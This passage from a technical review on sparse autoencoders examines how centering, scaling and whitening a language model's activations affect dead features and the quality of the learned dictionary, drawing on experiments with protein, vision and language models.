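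$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t x_t x_t^\top = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top.$$

For a unit vector $u$, this gives $u^\top T u = u^\top \Sigma u + (u^\top\mu)^2$. Directions perpendicular to the mean keep their ordinary variance, while the direction of the mean gains $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. If the mean is large enough, the first component points almost along it, even if the data vary little in that direction.

Suppose three uncorrelated coordinates have variances 9, 4 and 1, and their mean is $(0, 6, 8)$.

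| Component | Centered PCA | Share | Uncentered PCA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | coordinate 1 | 64.3% | 0.8° from the mean | 89.6% |
| Second | coordinate 2 | 28.6% | coordinate 1 | 7.9% |
| Third | coordinate 3 | 7.1% | mixture of coordinates 2 and 3 | 2.5% |

The centered PC1 is still present as the second component. *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (Cadima and Jolliffe, 2009) derives exact results and bounds connecting the two analyses, and concludes that the analyses have more in common than one might suppose. Cadima and Jolliffe's later review adds that this is especially true when the mean is large. In the earlier example of four tokens with mean $(12, 0)$, the first component is even the same in both analyses. It is the first coordinate, but its share rises from 80% to 99.3% without centering. A dominant first component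 in uncentered data is therefore weak evidence about how the data vary.

Similarly, the one-direction dictionary described earlier chooses PC1 only because it has a free bias. Without one, it would choose the first uncentered component.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

An SAE's decoder bias is a free offset, so centering does not change what the SAE can represent. Centering can therefore affect the result only through training, mainly by changing the starting point, since many recipes initialize the biases at zero.

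Simon and colleagues worked out what happens at that starting point. With zero biases, the pre-activation of feature $i$, its value before ReLU, is the inner product of its encoder row $w_i$ with the activation. It has two parts:

$$w_i^\top x = w_i^\top\mu + w_i^\top(x - \mu).$$

The first part is a shift, which is the same for every token, and the second is a signal that depends on the token. Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every token and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A row of length one with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate has a shift of 10 and a signal with a standard deviation of about 1, so its feature is active on every token. If the weight is −0.01, the shift is −10 and the feature is never active.

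The balance between the two parts depends on

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. Because $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$ is the total variance, the mean accounts for a share $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$ of the total second moment. That share is 50% at $\gamma = 1$ and 99% at $\gamma = 10$. It makes no difference how many coordinates the mean is spread over: a mean of 1,000 in one coordinate gives practically the same $\gamma$ as a mean of 316 in each of ten.

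### The two death formulas

The encoder rows start as random unit vectors. In high dimensions, the dot product of such a vector with the fixed vector $\mu$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$, so the shifts vary across features by this amount. By the same argument, a feature's signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$ across tokens.

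Take a feature with a shift of $-t$. It becomes active only on a token whose signal exceeds $t$. If the signals are normally distributed, the expected number of such tokens among $N$ is

$$N\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\sqrt d}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Simon and colleagues count the feature as dead if this number is below one. That happens when $t$ exceeds $C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. The share of features with a shift that far below zero is

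$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out. $C$ is 4.26 for $N = 100{,}000$ tokens and rises only to 4.75 for a million, so its exact value matters little.

A TopK SAE has a stricter requirement, since a feature must rank among the $k$ largest on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ between features by much more than any signal can change them, so nearly the same $k$ features win on every token. The winning level is about $t_k\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/m)$ for a dictionary of $m$ features. A feature dies if its shift is more than $C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$ below that level, which gives

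$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This share includes the features that ReLU alone would kill. For $k = 64$ and $m = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the two formulas give these values:

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| no upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

At most half the features can die under ReLU, because a random row is as likely to point away from the mean as toward it. Under TopK, all features can die except the 64 whose rows are most closely aligned with the mean. The first formula predicts one dead feature in 100,000 at $\gamma = 1$. The second formula is accurate only for $\gamma$ above about 3.

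### Testing the prediction

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations with 50 coordinates. Each activation combined five of 100 known directions and had a constant added to one coordinate. The number of dead features increased with $\gamma$ in every comparison. When they held the mean fixed and varied the standard deviations instead, the death rates followed the same curves, so the death rate depends on the ratio between the two.

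They then measured death at initialization in 454 layers from 19 models of text, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. Rank correlation measures only whether the order is right, but most layers were also close to the predicted ReLU curve, and the formulas have no fitted constants.

The layers that fell below the curve had signals with heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, a model of protein sequences and structures, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8.0 standard deviations from zero, compared with 4.3 for normal data. A few extreme tokens can therefore activate features that are dead according to the formula.

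The prediction also depends on how one measures $\gamma$. Before computing it, Simon and colleagues normalized each token's activation vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their spread, but they trained the SAEs on the original activations. At zero bias, the length of a token's vector does not affect which features rank highest on it, but a few very long vectors inflate $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ and make $\gamma$ look small. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model from Meta, $\gamma$ computed without normalization had a correlation of −0.61 with feature death, which is the wrong sign. In GPT-2, normalization multiplied $\gamma$ by 2.5 in the median layer. Anyone who uses $\gamma$ to decide whether to center should therefore compute it after this normalization.

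### Why the learned bias is slow

The decoder bias can learn the mean during training, but Simon and colleagues found that this only partly undoes the damage, because the two kinds of dead feature recover in different ways.

A dead feature receives no gradient through its own encoder weights, so it can revive only if something else changes. Features that are dead because TopK never selects them revive within about 200,000 steps, as the coefficients of the selected features shrink. Features whose pre-activations are always negative revive only after the bias changes. When the team froze the bias at $\gamma = 20$, the first group revived almost as before, but the second stayed dead throughout training.

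When $\gamma$ was 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. When $\gamma$ was about 20, it reached only 90% after two million steps. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, it reached between 50% and 70% in the same time, and 75% to 90% of the features were still dead at the end.

The bias learns the mean slowly for two reasons. A small change in an encoder weight has an effect proportional to the size of its input, whereas a change in the bias has the same effect whatever the input. Live features can therefore learn to reconstruct a large mean long before the bias does. After that, little error remains to push the bias toward the mean. With all the weights frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

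The absolute size of the mean also matters. In both layer 9 of ESM3 and one layer of AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, $\gamma$ is about 15 and about 98% of features start out dead. But the norm of the mean is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After equal training, 98% of features were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. This difference is consistent with the limit on how far Adam can move a bias in each step.

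Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, trains dead features to reconstruct the error that the live features leave. It helps at moderate $\gamma$, mainly by keeping pre-activations from falling below zero as the activations of the selected features shrink. However, AuxK applies ReLU first, so features with negative pre-activations get no gradient from it. It also does not make the bias learn noticeably faster.

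### What centering improves

Setting the decoder bias to $\mu$ before training is equivalent to centering if the encoder subtracts that bias, and it adds no computation when the SAE is used. Without centering, 83% of features started out dead on ESM3 and 98% on AlphaFold3. With centering, almost none did on ESM3 and fewer than 5% did on AlphaFold3. In a middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ was about 8, the share of features dead after training was about 75% without centering, about 25% with AuxK, and almost zero with centering.

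Simon and colleagues tested centering on synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, where the true directions are known. For each true direction, they took the highest cosine with any learned direction. The average over the true directions was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

For ESM3 they counted how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database had at least one matching feature, defined as an $F_1$ score above 0.7. ($F_1$ combines the share of a feature's detections that are right with the share of true cases it detects.)

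| Dictionary size | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered dictionary with 2,048 features matched more concepts than an uncentered one four times as large. Much of this gain probably comes from having more live features. In a related experiment with $k = 64$ instead of the 16 used here, only about 1,400 of 8,192 features were alive without centering. The concept count doesn't show whether centering improved individual features or only made more of them usable. It also comes from one layer of one model.

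Centering does not change the covariance of the activations. In the genomic model Evo1, where nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, it therefore reduced the share of features dead at initialization only from 96% to 73%. Nor does it remove the dominant PC1 in language models. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean of five million activations before training, and their figures for PC1's share of the variance are for the centered data.

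### Language models

The most dramatic results above come from protein models and synthetic data. Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried. For models with low $\gamma$, such as GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open language models from EleutherAI), centering made little difference to the number of dead features after training.

Before training, 32.7% of features were dead in layer 11 of GPT-2 and 10.3% in layer 18 of Pythia-410M, but with centering none were dead in either layer. The team trained its SAEs on middle layers, however, so the results do not establish that training alone would have revived the dead features in these two layers. The language models in the suite also have at most about 410 million parameters, far fewer than many models for which researchers now train dictionaries.

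An SAE trained at Anthropic also suggests that centering is not always necessary. In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Conerly and colleagues describe a ReLU SAE that takes uncentered activations. Its encoder does not subtract the decoder bias, and the encoder and decoder biases both start at zero. At the end of training, fewer than 1% of its features were dead, defined as inactive on ten million samples. The report does not give $\gamma$ for these activations, so the low share of dead features could be due to a small mean, the training method, or both.

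In such an encoder, each feature can in principle cancel its own shift, because

$$W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}(x - \mu) + (b_{\text{enc}} + W_{\text{enc}}\mu).$$

A feature that starts dead cannot learn this correction from the reconstruction error, which gives it no gradient, but a designer can supply the correction in advance. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, still start the decoder bias at zero, but they choose the encoder biases so that each feature is active at a target rate. Simon and colleagues point out that this implicitly accounts for the mean. Conerly and colleagues also add a small penalty on inactive features during training, which gives dead features a gradient.

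### Mean or geometric median

The mean minimizes the average squared distance to the activations, so it is the right baseline for FVU. But it is not always a good starting point for the bias, because a few extreme tokens can move it a long way. Suppose a coordinate equals 1 on 99 tokens and 1,001 on one other. Its mean is 11, so centering moves the 99 ordinary tokens from 1 to −10, ten times as far from zero.

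The geometric median minimizes the average distance to the tokens, while the mean minimizes the average squared distance. In this one-coordinate example it is the ordinary median, 1, so subtracting it moves the 99 tokens to zero. More generally, extreme values in fewer than half of the tokens cannot move it arbitrarily far. Gao and colleagues follow Bricken and colleagues in initializing their bias to the geometric median of a sample. Simon and colleagues adopt it as their default.

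The mean and the geometric median are close in 15 of the 19 models tested. In the other four, extreme tokens make the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. The table shows the share of features that are dead at initialization, in the layer of each model where the choice of center matters most.

| Model | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
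| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of these layers, subtracting the mean was worse than not centering. ModernBERT is a language model that encodes text without generating it, so the problem is not confined to vision. However, these are the most extreme layers, and the figures are for untrained dictionaries.

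Simon and colleagues justify the geometric median partly by calling it affine-equivariant, meaning that it transforms along with the data under any invertible linear map and shift. The mean has this property, but the geometric median has it only for shifts, rotations and uniform scaling. If a researcher divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the geometric median of the scaled data is generally not the scaled geometric median. Researchers who use the geometric median therefore have to specify whether they center before or after scaling.

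### The point a learned bias settles on

Centering and a learned bias look like two ways of doing the same thing, but a fully trained bias generally does not equal the mean. With the coefficients held fixed, the offset that minimizes squared error is

$$b = \mu - \sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,d_i,$$

the mean minus the average contribution of all the features. Because SAE coefficients are never negative, these average contributions do not cancel as they would for principal component scores.

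A small experiment in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) illustrates the formula. They generated activations from two independent, perpendicular features of strength one, present on 25% and 20% of samples, and trained an SAE with room for only one feature. The SAE learned the more common feature, and its decoder bias pointed along the other with a length of 0.2. The mean of the data also contains 0.25 of the more common feature, but the bias lacked that part because the SAE already represented that feature with a coefficient.

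The offset therefore contains the average of whatever the dictionary does not represent. Adding a feature for the second direction would change the offset but not the mean of the data.

This also explains why a learned bias is still necessary after subtracting the mean. After centering, a feature of strength one that is present on 25% of samples contributes 0.75 when it is present and −0.25 when it is absent. A single direction with nonnegative coefficients cannot represent both values. A learned bias of −0.25 along that direction restores the original zero. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean and also keep a decoder bias that starts at zero. The mean gives the encoder a good starting point, and the learned bias then determines what a coefficient of zero represents.

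Subtracting a learned bias can have side effects. Templeton, Batson and Henighan examined a cluster of very rarely active features in the SAEs of *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, February 2024). A replication by Neel Nanda had found that the encoder rows of such features pointed in nearly the same direction, and that this direction recurred across random seeds. Templeton et al. propose that subtracting the decoder bias gave some weakly active neurons a constant nonzero value at the encoder's input. By putting weights of the opposite sign on these neurons, the encoder could create an extra negative bias that suppressed the features. If so, the shared direction resulted from the bias subtraction, and its recurrence across seeds was not evidence of a concept in the model.

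### Reading a feature against its corpus

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the training mean from its activations and describes the resulting features as variation around an average pattern. This describes the SAE's input well, but the coefficients are relative to the SAE's whole offset, including any learned bias. Rajamanoharan and colleagues accordingly identify the decoder bias with the centering term in their sparse decomposition.

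In either case the reference point depends on the corpus. Anything common to every training token belongs to the offset and needs no feature. A property shared by most tokens can also end up in the offset, so that the dictionary has a feature for the exceptions instead. Suppose 90% of a corpus is English and English tokens have an extra component of length 10 in some direction. After centering, English tokens are at 1 along this direction and the others are at −9. An SAE with a learned bias could represent English with a feature active on 90% of tokens, with an average coefficient of 9 over all tokens. It could also put the English component in its offset and learn a feature in the opposite direction for other languages, active on 10% of tokens, with an average coefficient of 1 over all tokens. The L1 penalty favours the second solution because its average coefficient is smaller. If only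 10% of the corpus were English, the penalty would favour a feature for English.

Two dictionaries can therefore represent the same distinction with features that point in opposite directions. Delisle and Tan's sharing rate would not count these as a match, because it uses the signed cosine.

The length of the text passages can also change the mean. If one coordinate has a massive activation of 2,500 on the first token only, that token adds about 20 to the coordinate's mean when passages are 128 tokens long and about 0.6 when they are 4,096 tokens long. A researcher who reuses a published mean with a different passage length would subtract the wrong value.

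A similar problem arises when a researcher applies a trained dictionary to a new kind of text. If the dictionary subtracts the mean of prose, $\mu_A$, and the new text is code with mean $\mu_B$, the difference between the means shifts the pre-activation of feature $i$ by $w_i^\top(\mu_B - \mu_A)$ on every code token. The feature may then be active on most of the code because code differs from prose on average. Comparing its activity on code tokens with and without the supposed property would show whether it also responds to that property, since the shift is the same for both groups.

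## Scaling by layer, by token or by coordinate

Centering moves the origin without changing the differences between activations, whereas scaling changes those differences. Researchers can multiply all of a layer's activations by one number, each token's activation by its own number, or each coordinate by its own number. They call all three methods "normalization", although the methods affect a dictionary in very different ways.

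### One factor for each layer

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by a single factor does not change the relative weight of tokens or directions. Researchers do this to keep the L1 penalty $\lambda$ comparable between layers, since scaling the activations by $c$ is equivalent to using $\lambda/c$ on the unscaled ones. In their April 2024 report for Anthropic, Conerly and colleagues scale each dataset to a mean norm of $\sqrt d$ so that the same $\lambda$ will mean the same thing in transformers of different sizes.

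Later papers describe this convention differently. *Gemma Scope* presents it as a normalization of the dataset, whereas Simon and colleagues treat it as a step that gives every token the norm $\sqrt d$. The Anthropic report supports the first reading, because it scales the dataset "by a single constant". Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which Simon and colleagues cite, also uses one scalar, chosen so that the average squared norm is $d$. A January 2025 report in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread again uses a single constant. Experiments with per-token rescaling therefore do not test Anthropic's recipe.

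Setting the mean norm to $\sqrt d$ and setting the mean squared norm to $d$ have nearly the same effect when all tokens have similar norms, but not when a few norms are extreme. Suppose one token in 100 has a norm of 3,000 and the rest have a norm of 100. The mean norm is 129, but the square root of the mean squared norm is 316. Under the second rule, the ordinary tokens' norms are smaller by a factor of 2.4, and the same $\lambda$ penalizes these tokens 2.4 times as heavily. *Gemma Scope* reduces this problem by leaving out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text.

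The choice of target also matters because other settings depend on scale. *Gemma Scope* sets the mean squared norm to one instead of $d$. For Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 coordinates, this makes the activations 48 times shorter than under the $\sqrt d$ convention, so Anthropic's suggested default of $\lambda = 5$ would correspond to 0.10. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* also set a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and a bandwidth determines how close a value must be to the threshold to influence the threshold during training. *Gemma Scope* found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across several layers and sites, but only for inputs with a mean squared norm of one.

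Neither a target norm of $\sqrt d$ nor a target norm of one makes $\lambda$ fully comparable between models of different widths. If $k$ perpendicular features contribute equally to an activation of norm $\sqrt d$, their coefficients add up to $\sqrt{kd}$, so the penalty relative to the activation's squared norm is $\lambda\sqrt{k/d}$. This relative penalty stays the same in a wider model only if the number of active features grows in proportion to the width. With a norm of one, it is $\lambda\sqrt k$, which stays the same if the number of active features does.

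The normalized sparse autoencoder (NSAE), an early proposal for making layers comparable, adjusts the loss for each layer's scale instead of rescaling the activations. It passes each coefficient through a function that keeps it below one and lets the decoder columns have any length. Because the coefficients cannot grow with the activations, the weight on the L1 penalty has to increase with the square of the layer's mean norm for the penalty to stay in proportion to the squared error. In an ordinary SAE the coefficients do grow, so the weight only has to increase in proportion to the norm.

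On GPT-2, the NSAE removed the tendency for layers whose activations have larger norms to use more features, and it largely eliminated shrinkage. Replacing the activations with the NSAE's reconstructions affected the model's predictions about as much as using a standard SAE's reconstructions, but the NSAE learned more slowly. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of SAE differed by up to a factor of two in their average number of active features.

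### Dividing each token by its norm

Per-token division changes the loss in a way that no fixed matrix can. If an SAE reconstructs $x/\lVert x\rVert$ as $\hat y$, the corresponding reconstruction of the original activation is $\hat x = \lVert x\rVert\,\hat y$, and

$$\left\lVert \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} - \hat y\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

Scaling by token divides each activation by its own norm, so the SAE minimizes the relative error on each token. For example, the activations $(6, 8)$ and $(60, 80)$ have norms 10 and 100. Without scaling, an error of 10% of the norm adds 1 to the squared-error loss for the first token and 100 for the second. With scaling, it adds 0.01 for each.

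Both tokens also become $(0.6, 0.8)$, so no feature in the dictionary can distinguish them. Researchers can store each token's norm and multiply the reconstruction by it afterwards, as Delisle and Tan do. This restores the magnitude, but the dictionary still has no feature for it.

With an L1 penalty, dividing each token's activation by its norm also changes which features are active. The usual shrinkage of $\lambda/2$ becomes $\lambda\lVert x\rVert/2$ in the original units. With $\lambda = 0.2$, this is 1 for a token of norm 10 and 10 for a token of norm 100, so a feature of size 5 would appear on the first token but not the second.

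Per-token division also limits the influence of extreme tokens. Suppose the tokens of norm 3,000 in the example above all point in the same direction and the ordinary tokens average zero. The extreme tokens then account for 90% of the total variance before division and 1% after. This helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary has similar total and content FVU in the normalized space but not in the original space.

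### What the next layer reads

The main argument for dividing by the norm is that the model does the same. Most recent language models apply RMSNorm to the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward sublayer reads it. As Naihin and Stambler write it, the operation is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\odot g,$$

where $g$ is a learned vector of gains and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A sublayer therefore receives the same input from $(6, 8)$ as from $(60, 80)$. An SAE trained on the raw stream spends part of its capacity on a difference that this sublayer cannot detect.

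Naihin and Stambler tested how much magnitude matters by swapping either the directions or the norms of random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms, measured by KL divergence. This shows that direction carries most of the information, but the ratio also depends on how much tokens differ in direction and in norm. If most tokens have similar norms, swapping those norms changes little, however the model uses magnitude.

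The argument against dividing by the norm is that sublayers add their output to the unnormalized residual stream. RMSNorm maps $(6, 8)$ and $(60, 80)$ to the same vector, so the next feed-forward network adds the same output to both. If that output is $(8, -6)$, the short activation becomes $(14, 2)$ and turns by 45°. The long one becomes $(68, 74)$ and turns by less than 6°, so the following sublayer receives very different inputs from the two tokens. The norm thus determines how strongly later additions can change what a token represents, even though RMSNorm removes it from each sublayer's input.

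The first argument applies less well when the mean is subtracted before scaling. RMSNorm divides by the norm of $x$, but many SAE recipes subtract the mean and then divide by the norm of $x - \mu$, which does not reproduce the input that the model's layers receive. This also gives a token whose activation is close to the mean as much weight as any other, although its centered activation may be mostly noise.

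GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a token's coordinates before dividing. Gao and colleagues also subtract this average, then divide by the norm of what remains. The result matches the input to GPT-2's next sublayer, apart from a constant factor and the learned gains and biases. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average, so doing so in an RMSNorm model removes a direction that the next sublayer uses.

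### Experiments on token norms

Naihin and Stambler's encoder score provides only indirect evidence for ignoring magnitude, because it leaves the input and the loss alone. The score is proportional to

$$\lVert x_c\rVert^a\cos(x_c, w_i),$$

where $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder bias. With $a = 1$ this is the usual inner product, and with $a = 0$ it ignores the norm. Training started at $a = 0$ and settled at about 0.26, so a token ten times as long as another in the same direction scores only 1.8 times as high. When every feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

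When Naihin and Stambler fixed $a$ at zero, however, training collapsed. The decoder still had to reconstruct activations with their original norm, but the encoder no longer received that norm. An SAE trained on normalized tokens avoids this problem because it doesn't have to reconstruct the norm.

On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. Those made with the new score were closer but still too short, at 0.55 times the length. Most features in the standard dictionary had no counterpart in the other dictionary, and 86% of these features' activity fell on the same quarter of tokens. Naihin and Stambler conclude that such features detect magnitude. But about the same share of features in both dictionaries were interpretable in an automated test, so some of these features may represent content that happens to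 occur on tokens with large norms.

Dividing the input by its norm changes both the encoder's scores and the weight of each token in the loss. Naihin and Stambler's results suggest that the change in scores matters more, because reweighting the loss reproduced little of the new scores' gain in classification accuracy. When they kept a trained dictionary's weights and replaced only its score, accuracy moved to the level typical of the replacement. Some of the gain must therefore come from how the encoder measures a feature rather than from better directions.

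The standard score, however, was better at classifying sentiment, and it did about as well in deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. Naihin and Stambler suggest that magnitude carries usable information in these cases, but they did not test this directly.

**Dead features in a protein model.** Simon and colleagues tested LayerNorm followed by rescaling to $\sqrt d$ on the protein model ESM3. The share of dead features after training fell from about 75% to about 20%, but the dictionary matched fewer biological concepts than the baseline. Centering had both reduced dead features and increased concept matches.

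The theory of feature death would predict this partial reduction. The division cannot revive features at initialization, because their ranking does not depend on a token's length. But it shortens the mean to a norm of at most $\sqrt d$, so the bias has less distance to cover during training. In Simon and colleagues' models $\sqrt d$ is at most 64, whereas the mean in one layer of ESM3 has a norm of about 500.

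On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, the same normalization did not prevent feature death, and it recovered the true directions less well than centering did. There the mean makes up 99.9% of the average squared norm, so all tokens have almost the same length, and dividing each by its norm is close to scaling them all by the same factor.

**Reconstruction in language models.** Delisle and Tan compared SAEs trained on centered activations with SAEs whose inputs they also normalized token by token. For each token, they subtracted the average of its coordinates and divided by the norm, then undid both steps before measuring the error. The last two columns of the table give the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations. All figures are averages over three seeds.

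| Model | Content FVU, centered only | Content FVU, also normalized | Prediction loss, centered only | Prediction loss, also normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 4.114 | 4.129 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221 | 0.222 | 3.196 | 3.201 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 | 0.195 | 3.042 | 3.038 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323 | 0.474 | 2.505 | 2.656 |

Normalization made little difference in three of the models but raised the content FVU of Qwen-2.5-7B by almost half. Measuring the error in the original units favours the centered-only SAEs, because they are trained to minimize it. The prediction loss does not have this bias, and it also rose in Qwen-2.5-7B.

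Tokens with extremely long activations are a likely explanation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance. If a token's activation is 100 times as long as a typical one, an error of 1% of its length is as large as a typical activation. Training on normalized activations does not push the SAE to make the relative error on such a token smaller than on any other, but multiplying by the stored norm turns it into a large absolute error. Delisle and Tan did not report the normalized SAE's error on ordinary tokens alone, which would test this explanation.

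In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, dividing by the norm without first subtracting the coordinate average changed the content FVU by less than 0.2%. The paper does not report this variant for Gemma-2-2B or Qwen-2.5-7B, which use RMSNorm, where the coordinate average has no special role.

### Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation corresponds to correlation PCA. In Jolliffe's blood measurements, an analyst could reasonably want variables such as platelets and sodium to have equal influence. But the coordinates of a residual stream aren't named quantities like these, and in an RMSNorm model the choice of coordinates may be arbitrary.

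The argument starts by absorbing the gains $g$ into the weights that follow them. Each sublayer then multiplies $\sqrt d\,x/\lVert x\rVert$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and later adds the output of a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$, one can multiply the token embeddings and every $W_{\text{out}}$ by $Q$, and replace every $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$. The stream becomes $Qx$, which has the same norm as $x$, so each sublayer computes

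$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top\,\sqrt d\,\frac{Qx}{\lVert Qx\rVert} = W_{\text{in}}\,\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

exactly as before. With the same change to the final layer, the rewritten model makes the same predictions on every text, apart from rounding.

Scaling by a global factor, dividing by each token's norm and whitening all give equivalent dictionary problems for the original and rotated versions of the model, but dividing by coordinate standard deviations does not. Suppose that PC1 holds 97% of the variance in a stream with 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2, and that the rest is spread evenly over the other directions. If PC1 lies along a single coordinate, dividing by the standard deviations reduces its share to 1/768, as whitening would. If a rotation spreads PC1 evenly over all the coordinates, they all have the same standard deviation, so the division is a global factor and PC1 keeps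 its 97%. The two versions would therefore give an SAE very different problems, even though they compute the same function.

A LayerNorm model allows similar rotations if we first remove each token's coordinate average from everything the model writes to the stream. LayerNorm discards this average anyway, and without it, LayerNorm does the same as RMSNorm.

Gemma 2 is harder to rewrite because it also applies RMSNorm to each sublayer's output, multiplying each coordinate by a gain before adding the output to the residual stream. Rotating the stream would require replacing those gains with a full matrix. The new model would compute the same function but would no longer have Gemma 2's architecture.

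### Do the coordinates have a special role?

One argument for per-coordinate scaling is that trained models do not use a random set of axes, even though the architecture permits any rotation. In a LessWrong post on "outlier channels", Caples and Neuhaus note that theory predicts similar scales for all coordinates of the residual stream, but the actual scales vary widely. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) had already ruled out several causes and provisionally attributed the variation to Adam's separate treatment of each coordinate.

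*All Bark and No Bite* (William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel, 2021) gives a practical reason for standardizing each coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three "rogue dimensions" often dominate the cosine similarity between a language model's representations of words in context. These were often not the coordinates that mattered most to the model's behaviour. Standardizing each coordinate corrected the similarity measure. An SAE's encoder also relies on inner products, so standardizing could plausibly help it in the same way.

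These findings weaken the rotation argument without refuting it. They show that a model's own axes differ from random ones, but not that a coordinate's standard deviation is the right unit for measuring errors in it. If a coordinate is large only because of how Adam works, its scale resembles an arbitrary unit, and it makes sense to divide by it. If the model relies on the large values, as LLaMA2-7B does on its massive activations, dividing gives errors in that coordinate too little weight.

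The gains in RMSNorm multiply each coordinate just before it enters a sublayer, and Naihin and Stambler suggest including them in the encoder's score. But the gains are not unique, because doubling one gain and halving the weights applied to that coordinate leaves the sublayer's output unchanged. A scale based on how the model uses each coordinate would have to combine the gains with those weights.

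We found no experiment that compares SAEs trained with and without dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Delisle and Tan compare preprocessing methods but do not include this one. *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses this kind of scaling for a TopK SAE on a weather model. According to the paper, the means and standard deviations come from all the locations in a single weather map, so the scaling changes from one map to the next. A coordinate that is equally high everywhere on a map becomes zero, so the SAE cannot detect that the whole map is unusual.

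To test directly whether the model's own axes matter, a researcher could standardize the coordinates of the original activations and, as a control, those of a randomly rotated copy, then train SAEs on both. If standardization improved the features only in the original coordinates, the axes would matter. If it helped equally after the rotation, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as a change in the overall scale.

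## Whitening: giving every direction equal variance

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation leaves the coordinates correlated, so a few directions can still hold most of the variance. Whitening also removes the correlations. Researchers have whitened images before sparse coding since the 1990s, but experiments on language models are recent and have had mixed results.

### The algorithm

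Training an SAE on whitened activations takes five steps:

1. Collect a sample of activations, compute their mean $\mu$ and subtract it.
2. Compute the covariance matrix and decompose it as $\Sigma = EDE^\top$. The columns of $E$ are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances $\lambda_i$.
3. Take each centered activation's inner product with every principal direction and divide the $i$-th result by $\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. This gives $y = (D + \varepsilon I)^{-1/2}E^\top(x - \mu)$.
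4. Train the SAE on $y$.
5. To return to the original units, multiply the $i$-th coordinate of the reconstruction by $\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}$, then multiply the vector by $E$ and add $\mu$.

With $\varepsilon = 0$, every coordinate of $y$ has variance one. With $\varepsilon > 0$, direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \varepsilon)$, and whitening scales no direction by more than $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the following example, the largest variance is 100.

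| Original variance | Multiplier with $\varepsilon = 0$ | New variance | Multiplier with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
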